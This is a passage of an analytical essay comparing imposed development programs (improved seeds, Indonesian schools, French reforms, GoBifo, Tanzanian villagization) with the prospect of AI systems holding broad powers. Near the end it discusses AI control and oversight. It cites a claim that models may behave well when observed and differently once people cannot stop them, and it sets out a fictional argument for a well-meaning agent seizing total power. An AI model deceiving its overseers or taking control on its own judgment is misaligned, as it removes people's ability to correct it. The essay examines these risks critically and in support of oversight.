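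In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) measured how improved seeds affected yields in 90 developing countries. Improved rice and wheat became widely available in 1965, improved lentils and chickpeas in the early 1980s, and improved varieties of most root crops later still. The researchers could thus compare crops that had improved seeds with crops in the same country and year that did not. A drought that hurt every crop equally would not distort this comparison. They estimate that the new seeds raised food-crop yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010.

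They then compared countries by how much they had relied on the crops that improved. They calculate that a ten-year delay in the new seeds would have left income per person in the developing world 17% lower in 2010. It would also have added 223 million people to the population, because the seeds led families to have fewer children.

The income estimate is less certain than the yield estimate because many countries that grew a lot of rice and wheat were in Asia, where incomes may have risen quickly for other reasons. Gollin served on an advisory panel of the network that runs the breeding centers while working on early drafts of the paper.

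The benefits were also uneven. Families who lived on cassava or sorghum gained little for decades. In today's least developed countries, a ten-year delay would have cost $392 per person in 2010, compared with $1,273 across all the countries studied.

The main objections to the Green Revolution are environmental. Gollin and colleagues find that the new seeds tended to reduce the amount of farmland, which counters the objection that more profitable farming leads people to clear more forest. Other objections are harder to answer. The new varieties needed a lot of water and fertilizer. Cheap or free electricity encouraged farmers in the Indian state of Punjab to pump groundwater faster than rain replaced it. Fertilizer washed into rivers, and a few new varieties displaced many old ones. Yield and income figures include the extra grain but not the loss of groundwater, so they overstate the gain.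 Different water and electricity policies could have prevented some of this damage without giving up the seeds.

Some governments corrected their mistakes. In Indonesia, heavy spraying killed the spiders that ate a major rice pest, and the pest multiplied. In 1986 the government banned 57 insecticides from rice fields and began teaching farmers to spray less.

### Indonesia's new schools

Indonesia's school-building program provoked a wave of new Islamic schools, but it also seems to have given children more education. The government planned to build the most schools where the most children were out of school. By 1979 it had built one school for roughly every 500 children, and enrollment among children aged 7 to 12 rose from 69% in 1973 to 83% by 1978.

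In *Schooling and Labor Market Consequences of School Construction in Indonesia*, Esther Duflo (2001) used difference-in-differences to estimate the program's effect. Men who were 12 or older in 1974 had mostly left primary school before the new schools opened, while boys aged 2 to 6 could attend them from the start of their schooling. The table shows the average years of schooling of those earning a wage in 1995.

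| | Aged 12–17 in 1974 | Aged 2–6 in 1974 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions that got more schools | 8.02 | 8.49 | +0.47 |
| Regions that got fewer | 9.40 | 9.76 | +0.36 |

Schooling rose by about a tenth of a year more in the regions that got more schools. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, but Duflo's fuller analysis, which used the exact number of schools in each district, gave clearer results. Each new school per 1,000 children added 0.12 to 0.19 years of education and raised wages by 1.5% to 2.7%.

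In a comment on the study, Roodman (2022) identified copying errors, which Duflo accepted, in the data for about 10% of districts. He also allowed for similarities among people from the same district and reversed some choices that Duflo had not explained. Most of the headline results then became too weak to rely on.

Another pattern that survived is that the share of boys who finished primary school began to rise faster in districts that got more schools, starting with the first boys young enough to use them. Roodman still thinks the best explanation is that the schools raised education and, through it, wages, though he is less confident than Duflo was.

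### French law in Germany

French armies occupied parts of Germany after 1792 and imposed French laws that made people equal before the law and abolished serfdom and the guilds, which controlled who could work in a trade. The French wanted to break the power of nobles, clergy and leading urban families, and to surround France with friendly states. Their soldiers also plundered the areas they occupied.

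Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011), in *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, asked whether the reforms helped the economy anyway. They studied 19 German territories but lacked reliable income figures, so they used the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. Their main comparison covers the 13 territories west of the Elbe.

| Share living in towns | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
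| Territories under French control | 8.1% | 11.8% | 15.0% | 43.6% |
| Other territories | 7.7% | 8.5% | 12.4% | 35.6% |
| Gap, in points | 0.4 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 8.0 |

Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues estimate that 19 years of French rule, the longest any territory had, raised the share of people living in cities by about 12 percentage points by 1900. They argue that the effect took so long because the reforms mattered most once factories spread. In Cologne and Aachen, for example, guild rules had delayed the use of new spinning machines.

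The estimate for 1900 is based on so few territories that it could easily be due to chance. The results for 1850, 1875 and 1900 together are stronger, but only if larger territories are given more weight. The gap was already 3.3 points in 1800, when French law was only a few years old in the Rhineland and had not reached most of the other territories.

Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, argue that the study misdates some reforms and that many reforms lasted only three to six years, too short a time to matter decades later. They think coal and earlier industry explain which regions did well. Excluding the coal-rich Ruhr hardly changes the study's result, but this does not account for earlier industry, such as the mechanized spinning mill that the Rhineland had by 1784.

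The economist Jeremy Edwards used more detailed data from 447 Prussian counties in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?* (2021). Of the 238 counties that had been under French control, 204 were in the west, which was already more developed. Once Edwards accounted for regional differences, he found no benefit from French rule. Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues had also adjusted for how far east each territory lay, which increased their estimate of the benefit. But their sample of 13 territories was too small to separate the effect of French law from everything else that made the Rhineland unusual.

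The benefit is therefore doubtful, but neither side found lasting economic harm. This is still evidence against the view, which Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues attribute to Hayek, that institutions have to develop gradually and can't be designed. It may have helped that the French mostly removed restrictions. Once a guild lost its power, a weaver could buy a machine or keep working by hand, whereas a Tanzanian family had to live where officials put it.

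### When local control serves a few

The guilds were a form of local control, which their members used to keep other people out. Economists call this elite capture, which happens when the most powerful people in a place take over something meant for everyone.

The historian Daniel Immerwahr shows in *Thinking Small* (2015) that American experts promoted village-led development in the 1950s, a period better known for dams and factories. The American planner Albert Mayer began a pilot project in northern India in 1948, and from 1952 the Indian government extended the idea across the countryside. The program's workers were supposed to help each village identify its own needs and meet them largely with its own labor.

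A landlord and a landless laborer in the same village had different needs, and a program that treated them as one community usually left the landlord in charge. In the Philippines, the government and its American advisers favored community projects partly to calm a peasant rebellion without redistributing land. According to Immerwahr, many of these programs disappointed their supporters, and later enthusiasts for local participation had largely forgotten them.

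Ghazala Mansuri and Vijayendra Rao reviewed about 500 studies for the World Bank in *Localizing Development* (2013). They found that people who took part in local projects tended to be richer, better educated and better connected than their neighbors. Capture by local elites was worse in remote and unequal places. Giving communities control often improved services a little, but it worked best where a higher level of government supervised the projects and answered to the public. Mansuri and Rao point out that most of these projects weren't truly local, since a government or donor had set them up and written the rules.

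Capture isn't inevitable, however. Malawi's chiefs favored their relatives when they gave out food aid, but the people who ranked households at meetings in Indonesia did not favor theirs.

The best test of whether a program can change who holds power in a village is GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio), a project run by Sierra Leone's government. The economists Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel report the results in *Reshaping Institutions* (2012). They chose 118 of 236 villages at random to take part. Each village got about $4,700, or roughly $100 per household, and regular visits from staff who encouraged residents to include women and young people in decisions.

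By 2009 the GoBifo villages had better public facilities and more trade than the others. To find out whether power had shifted too, the researchers offered all 236 villages a choice between two small gifts and watched who spoke when residents discussed it. They also offered vouchers for building materials, which a village could use only if it raised some of the money itself. Women and young people had no more influence in the GoBifo villages than in the others, and the GoBifo villages were no better at raising money.

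Casey and colleagues committed in advance to the outcomes they would examine. They showed that without this commitment, someone could have picked results from the same data to argue either that GoBifo strengthened local institutions or that it weakened them.

A follow-up study 11 years after the project began found that the gains in public facilities and trade had lasted, along with modest improvements in how villages governed themselves. In another experiment, these villages competed for building grants. They did better when residents who had scored well on a short test of relevant skills handled the work than when the chief ran it as usual. Choosing residents this way helped more than GoBifo's training in participation had.

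GoBifo was therefore a reasonable way to get a useful building, but not to change who was in charge. The study compared GoBifo with no program, so it doesn't show whether a ministry would have spent the money better.

### What the successes had in common

The table compares the four imposed programs with Tanzania's forced villages. Several of the entries are matters of judgment.

| | Did people already want it? | Was the result measurable? | Did the method work in many places? | Could people refuse? | Did planners correct mistakes? |
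|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox eradication | Mostly | Yes, cases | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Improved seeds | Yes | Yes, harvests | For some crops | Usually | Partly |
| Indonesia's schools | The education, not the ideology | Yes, enrollment | Mostly | Yes | Unclear |
| French reforms | Some did | Not at the time | Disputed | Guilds and nobles could not | Little |
| Tanzania's villages | The services, not the move | Officials mostly counted people moved | No | Not after 1973 | Little |

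The two clearest successes, smallpox eradication and improved seeds, come closest to having all five features. Tanzania's serviced city plots also had several of them, since families wanted the plots and built their own houses. But anyone filling in such a table already knows how each program ended, so they can easily see the features in the successes and overlook them in the failures.

Several cases don't fit the pattern of imposed programs failing. The smallpox vaccination campaign succeeded even though officials forced some people to accept the vaccine. Benin's first pupils prospered, although officials and priests had picked them. The French reforms may have helped Germany even though they were not widely wanted and were corrected little along the way.

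Other programs had most of the features and still had disappointing results. Ahmedabad's housing lottery offered women houses they had asked for and could turn down, yet the winners ended up no better off on average. The malaria campaign had a popular goal and could count its results, but its method stopped working.

As with schooling, freedom to refuse seems to do more to limit harm than to make a program work. Planners can also take refusals as a warning that something is wrong. Tanzania's government had six years of such warnings before it began to move everyone by force.

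A measurable result helps only if it is the one people care about. The number of smallpox cases was such a result, but the number of vaccinations and the number of Tanzanians living in villages were not.

### The cost of waiting

Consulting people and running trials take time, and people can die while they wait. In 1967, smallpox killed about 5,500 people a day. Donald Henderson, who led the WHO's campaign against it, estimated that it killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to Our World in Data. That is more than six times the highest estimate of deaths in the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. Most of the people smallpox killed were born long after the vaccine was invented, in places where governments had failed to get it to them.

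Postponing the whole smallpox program by a month in 1967 might have led to about 170,000 more deaths. That is a strong argument for moving fast, but a weaker one for breaking into a house in Bihar in 1975, when the disease survived in only a few countries and a team could usually vaccinate the neighbors while it kept talking to the family. Officials could reply that one missed case might undo years of work, and they had seen refugees carry smallpox back into Bangladesh. Nobody tried a purely voluntary campaign in similar districts at the same time, so it is uncertain whether officials could have eradicated the disease without force.

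The argument from urgency also requires a method that works. The planners of the Groundnut Scheme and of Tanzania's villages were in a hurry too, but they had no method as well proven as a vaccine, so waiting a year would have done much less harm than going ahead did.

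## Which lessons carry over to AI systems with broad powers

A colonial district officer might spend two years in a region without learning its language. An AI system could speak the language on its first day, so it would not repeat the mistakes officers made because they couldn't speak it. But a family that refuses vaccines because soldiers once injected a grandfather at gunpoint might refuse them from an AI-run clinic too.

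This contrast suggests a test for how far the history applies to AI. A lesson carries over if the original failure came from something an AI system shares with past interveners, such as an owner with interests of its own, or from the people whose lives the program changed. It doesn't carry over if the failure came from a human weakness that AI lacks. The test depends on knowing why a program failed, and historians still disagree about the causes of many famous failures.

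### Testing the lessons one at a time

The lesson about planners' ignorance of local conditions carries over only in part. AI can easily gather recorded facts, whether for a central office to use, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect, or for local people to use, as Thinking Machines wants. But even with a smarter planner, people may still misreport what they need, and some things can be learned only by trying them.

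An AI system earns no salary and has no career to advance, so some of the motives that corrupted colonial officials don't apply to it. But its owner may want to raise revenue or win an election. Even a system that sincerely tried to help farmers would work within the budget and goals its owner had set, as an honest colonial agronomist did. If nobody directed the system, its goals would depend on its training, which may have gone wrong.

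Distrust after compulsion comes from how people react to being forced, so we should expect it no matter who or what forces them. It might spread further with AI, because most people will find it as hard to tell one AI system from another as parents in Pakistan found it to tell honest vaccinators from those working for the CIA. The French teams used dangerous drugs as well as force, so nobody knows how much distrust a competent system would cause by force alone.

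Manufactured acceptance would probably be a bigger problem with AI, which could persuade people to approve of whoever governs them much faster than Tanzania's schools did.

The lesson about failed feedback still applies when the people in charge do not want bad news, as with Robodebt. AI can largely fix feedback failures caused only by slow information.

The lesson about rigid plans is the most mixed case. An AI system could adjust a grain quota every week, but buried pipes and finished houses would be as hard to move as before. On some matters, people also need a plan that the planner can't change. Makamu argues that farmers with secure plots have more reason to plant trees. A system that reassigned land whenever its forecasts improved would remove that reason.

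### What AI could do better, and what it could do worse

Suppose a government wants to spend an hour discussing a plan with each of a district's 200,000 adults. One officer working 2,000 hours a year would need a century, while a thousand copies of an AI system running around the clock could finish in nine days.

However, the system might not understand everyone equally well. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) argues that speech recognition can extend colonial government into digital systems when it favors colonial languages over Indigenous ones. Indonesia's experiment with poverty rankings also showed that listening to people is different from letting them decide.

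AI could also tailor a plan to each household. Tanzanian officials could hardly have designed 8,200 villages one by one, but an AI system could, and it might leave alone any village that already worked. The drawback is that people would lose the protection of shared rules. A family can easily notice it has been shortchanged when everyone on the street is supposed to get the same ration. But if every ration is different, nobody can tell a sensible adjustment from a mistake without seeing how the system calculated it.

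The Groundnut Scheme's planners skipped trials, and a planner with cheap, tireless labor would have little excuse for doing the same. But some damage takes a long time to appear however clever the planner is, as German foresters found with their second planting of spruce.

AI could also do harm more quickly. Tanzania's village campaign took years, so anyone willing to look had time to see that something was wrong. An AI system that could reorganize a country's farms in a month might finish before anyone complained.

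Copies of one model could also make the same mistake everywhere. Suppose 100 districts each have their own planner, and each planner has a 10% chance of a disastrous error. If the errors are independent, about ten districts will fail, and the chance that more than 20 do is less than 1 in 1,000. If one model makes the same choice for all of them, there is a 90% chance that none fail and a 10% chance that all do. The average number of failures is the same, but if the shared model errs, no healthy district remains to send food to the others.

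Copies of an AI system would face different conditions, so their errors would not match perfectly. Human planners also imitate one another, as Brasília's planners did when they followed Le Corbusier. But officials usually carry out a bad idea unevenly, and some quietly don't carry it out at all.

People could also avoid parts of past programs. Tanzanian villagers neglected the communal fields, and a third of Ahmedabad's lottery winners never moved into their houses. This limited the damage when a plan was bad. Incomplete reach also let researchers learn what a program had done, by comparing the people it reached with those it missed. An AI system that reached everyone at once would leave no comparison group, so even an honest government might be unable to tell whether the system was helping.

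### When compulsion would be worth it

Invented numbers can illustrate how sure a planner would have to be before taking away people's right to refuse. Suppose a scheme has probability p of making every participant better off by 10, and otherwise makes every participant worse off by 20. If joining is voluntary, 70% of people join when the scheme would help and 30% join when it would do harm, because they have some idea of what is good for them but are often wrong.

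Compulsion brings in the 30% who would have missed a good scheme, an average gain of 0.3 × 10 = 3 per person across the population. It also forces in the 70% who would have stayed out of a bad one, an average loss of 0.7 × 20 = 14. If p is the probability that the scheme is good, compulsion is better than voluntary participation only when 3p is greater than 14(1 − p), so p must be above 14/17, or about 0.82. If forcing people also creates distrust that harms each person by 1 whether or not the scheme works, p must be above 15/17, or about 0.88.

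| Chance that the scheme helps (p) | Average benefit if voluntary | If compulsory | If compulsory, with distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.85 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.90 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.95 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 7.5 |

When p is 0.80, the compulsory scheme does a lot of good on average. A government that compared it only with doing nothing would approve it and overlook the better voluntary version.

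Greater accuracy strengthens the case for compulsion. An AI system that discarded most bad schemes might raise p from 0.75 to 0.95, well past both thresholds. But the same system could also share its evidence with the people affected. Suppose that, with good explanations, 90% of people joined when a scheme would help and only 10% when it would do harm. Compulsion would then do better than a voluntary scheme only if p were above about 0.95, and once we count the harm from distrust, it could never do better.

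The benefit of making a scheme voluntary depends on explanations that help people tell good schemes from bad ones. If the AI system persuaded 95% of people to join whether the scheme was good or bad, a voluntary scheme would have almost the same results as a compulsory one, including when it did harm.

The threshold also rises with the size of the possible harm. If the harm to each person from a failed scheme is 200 instead of 20, compulsion requires p above about 0.98, even without counting distrust. But the example leaves out effects on neighbors, which can favor compulsion. A person who refuses a smallpox vaccine can infect someone else, while a farmer who refuses new seed mostly affects his own harvest.

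This is of little use unless somebody can find out what p is. The system's own estimate is weak evidence, because a system that misjudges a scheme may also misjudge its own chance of error. Outsiders could look at its record instead. If its true success rate were 88%, it would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 24 times in a row, so 24 straight successes would be fairly good evidence that its rate is higher. Showing a rate above 98% in the same way would take about 140 straight successes, and a country cannot repeat a program like village resettlement that many times to test the system.

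An AI system's good record might not predict how it would behave with more power. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that people are losing the ability to evaluate how the models act when they think nobody is watching. If so, a system could behave well in every trial and then behave differently once people could no longer stop it. Small trials would still be useful for testing whether a new seed grows, but they would be weaker evidence about whether it is safe to let the system decide where everyone must plant it.

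### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an AI tool that advises clinicians but leaves decisions to them. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. The tool, called AI Consult, checks an officer's notes as they are typed. A green check mark means it found no problem, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the officer can ignore. A red warning marks a serious concern, which the officer must acknowledge but can then leave the decision unchanged.

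NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which the tool helped. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. A yellow box prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a murmur she says she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits without knowing which officers had the tool, and found that those who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

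Penda had to adapt the tool to its clinics, using officers' comments to stop it from asking for tests the clinics couldn't do and details they didn't routinely collect. But in the first month, officers who saw the red warnings left serious problems uncorrected almost as often as officers who didn't see them. Penda then coached the officers and told each one how they ranked against colleagues at resolving warnings. Officers could still overrule the AI, but the ranking made that less comfortable.

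*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial, with 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics, that tested whether patients got better. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers estimated an effect between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. Officers with the tool did write better notes and treatment plans. Since treatment rarely failed in either group, better plans could do little to reduce failures further.

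A panel of Kenyan doctors also reviewed 1,000 red warnings:

| The panel's view of the AI's advice | Share |
|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate, definitely or mostly | 92% |
| Neutral | 4% |
| Unsafe or inappropriate, at least somewhat | 4% |

Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officer's decision whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases. A person who can overrule an AI system is therefore a weak safeguard if they often do so in the wrong cases.

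Penda shouldn't necessarily make officers obey the advice, even though it was good more often than the 88% that compulsion needs in the invented example. In the example, bad advice does twice as much harm as good advice does good. The real ratio could be higher, because the trial found no clear benefit to patients' health, so good advice may help only slightly on average, while one wrong drug can do serious damage. Penda also learned about the tool's faults partly from officers who were free to disagree with it.

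The design protects the officer's judgment more than the patient's. Patients never saw the AI's advice, although those in the trial agreed beforehand to an officer using such a tool. Patients could still refuse treatment, as at any clinic.

### Whether a capable system has a duty to help

Some people think restraint is wrong when people are suffering and a system could help them. In *On green*, Carlsmith finds this view in a 2009 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the story, wizards warn that a sorcerer called the Lord of Dark will destroy the natural balance of the world by casting a spell that gives him complete power over it. He answers that wizards in comfortable towers talk about balance when they don't want to bother helping people who are starving or dying of plague. The hero comes to agree and helps him cast the spell.

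The Lord of Dark in Yudkowsky's story has a point, given how many people smallpox killed after a vaccine existed. Before the spell takes effect, the hero has him touch a magic sword that kills anyone with bad intentions. He survives, which shows that he means well, but not whether his plan will work or who could stop him if it didn't. Carlsmith objects that, in the story, someone who answers to nobody gets unlimited power. Yudkowsky does not now want anyone to build superintelligent AI as fast as possible.

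Carlsmith, a philosopher who also worked on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, set out an alternative in a 2024 lecture at Stanford. He starts with an argument that he finds partly convincing and frightening. In this argument, nature is indifferent to us, and intelligent beings with different values may want very different futures. Someone who trusts neither nature nor other people's values may therefore conclude that the future will be good only if they control it. People usually worry about an AI system reasoning this way, but Carlsmith points out that the same argument would lead humans to seek control over one another.

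Carlsmith's answer draws on how people already live with those who disagree with them. If a neighbor spends every weekend on a pointless hobby in his backyard, you may not go in and rearrange the yard, even if you are right that he would enjoy something else more. But he may not torture anyone there. Carlsmith also thinks it is acceptable to change people's values through rational debate, but not through brainwashing. He still wants people to change the world, and he counts the end of smallpox as a triumph.

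A person's right to his own backyard does not depend on his choosing well, so he would keep it even if an AI could choose more accurately. The backyard comparison is less helpful where people share a river or can infect one another, because one household's choice then affects the next. Someone also has to decide where property lines fall, and colonial governments often wrote the property laws under which they took people's land.

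The duty to help and the duty to hold back conflict less than the story suggests, because a system can offer help without imposing it. In the invented example, when p is 0.90, the average benefit is 5.7 under a voluntary scheme, 7.0 under a compulsory one and zero with no scheme. A system that could make a vaccine but withheld it would deserve the Lord of Dark's criticism. One that offered the vaccine to everyone and accepted refusals would do most of the good that compulsion would. The hard cases are those where refusals endanger other people or an adult refuses on behalf of a child.

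### The owner as colonizer

Decolonial critics, who study how colonial patterns of power have outlasted the empires, would ask who owns an AI system before asking what its goals are. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, compare today's technology companies to the capitals from which empires ruled, with ordinary users and civic groups at the edge. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, a Google-owned AI lab. In their view, making the AI kinder would not settle who should own it, just as appointing kinder district officers would not have settled who should govern Kenya.

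They are also wary of projects that promise to use AI for social good. They list paternalism and too much faith in technical fixes among the root causes of failed development projects, and want communities to help design the systems that will affect them. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) similarly notes that colonizers justified their "civilizing missions" with medicine, living standards and development. It adds that decolonial work doesn't require people to reject existing technology, and that they can adapt it to serve Indigenous needs.

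They also worry that companies test products on people with less legal protection. Their example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm that tested its methods in elections in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection was weaker there. They say it intended to use the methods later in British and American elections.

This criticism partly applies to Penda's clinics. An American company paid for a study of its own model on patients in Nairobi, and Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool used in the later trial was outside its authority. But Kenyan health officials and an ethics committee approved the research, and Penda's own staff built the tool around local needs. The project looks more like the shared design that Mohamed and colleagues recommend than like Cambridge Analytica's work. Their concern about dependence remains, since a foreign company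 could still raise the price of the model or withdraw it, though Penda reduced that risk by making the tool work with other models.

*Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) reports fears in Africa and Latin America that AI will repeat colonial patterns of extraction and dependency, and describes rules that require foreign companies to work with local partners. Such rules could keep more of the money in the country, but a local partner may be a rich family firm with little interest in what villagers want. Tanzania's government was already independent when it forced people into villages. Local ownership addresses one historical cause of failure, but it doesn't guarantee that the people affected can refuse an intervention.

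Mohamed and colleagues admit that dividing the world into centers of power and their edges can oversimplify. Some of the people they criticize share part of their worry. Revell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named concentration of power and losing control of alignment as the two main dangers that could derail AI.

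### Keeping people in control

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but labs would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human empowerment as the reason both to build AI and to limit it. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future.

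*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes an argument for limiting AI that doesn't depend on the AI having bad motives. Even if the AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Under this proposal, the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. The history of modernization programs supports this concern, since sincere planners did great damage when nobody could correct them.

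The proposal is vague about how any of this would work. It suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen if one didn't, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Downes's commentary, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That may be too harsh, because OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real disadvantage to competitors. But the pause was voluntary, so OpenAI can decide to end it.

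Limiting an AI system's capability is different from limiting its authority. A model with modest capabilities could still do enormous harm if a government let it set grain quotas that no one could appeal, while a much more capable model might be fairly safe if it could only advise.

Talking about "humanity" as a whole can also obscure disagreements between people. Colonial subjects all lived under human control, but they seldom held that control themselves. A lab could satisfy OpenAI's first limit by showing that its engineers can monitor a model, even if the people whose water the model manages cannot see what it is doing or replace it.
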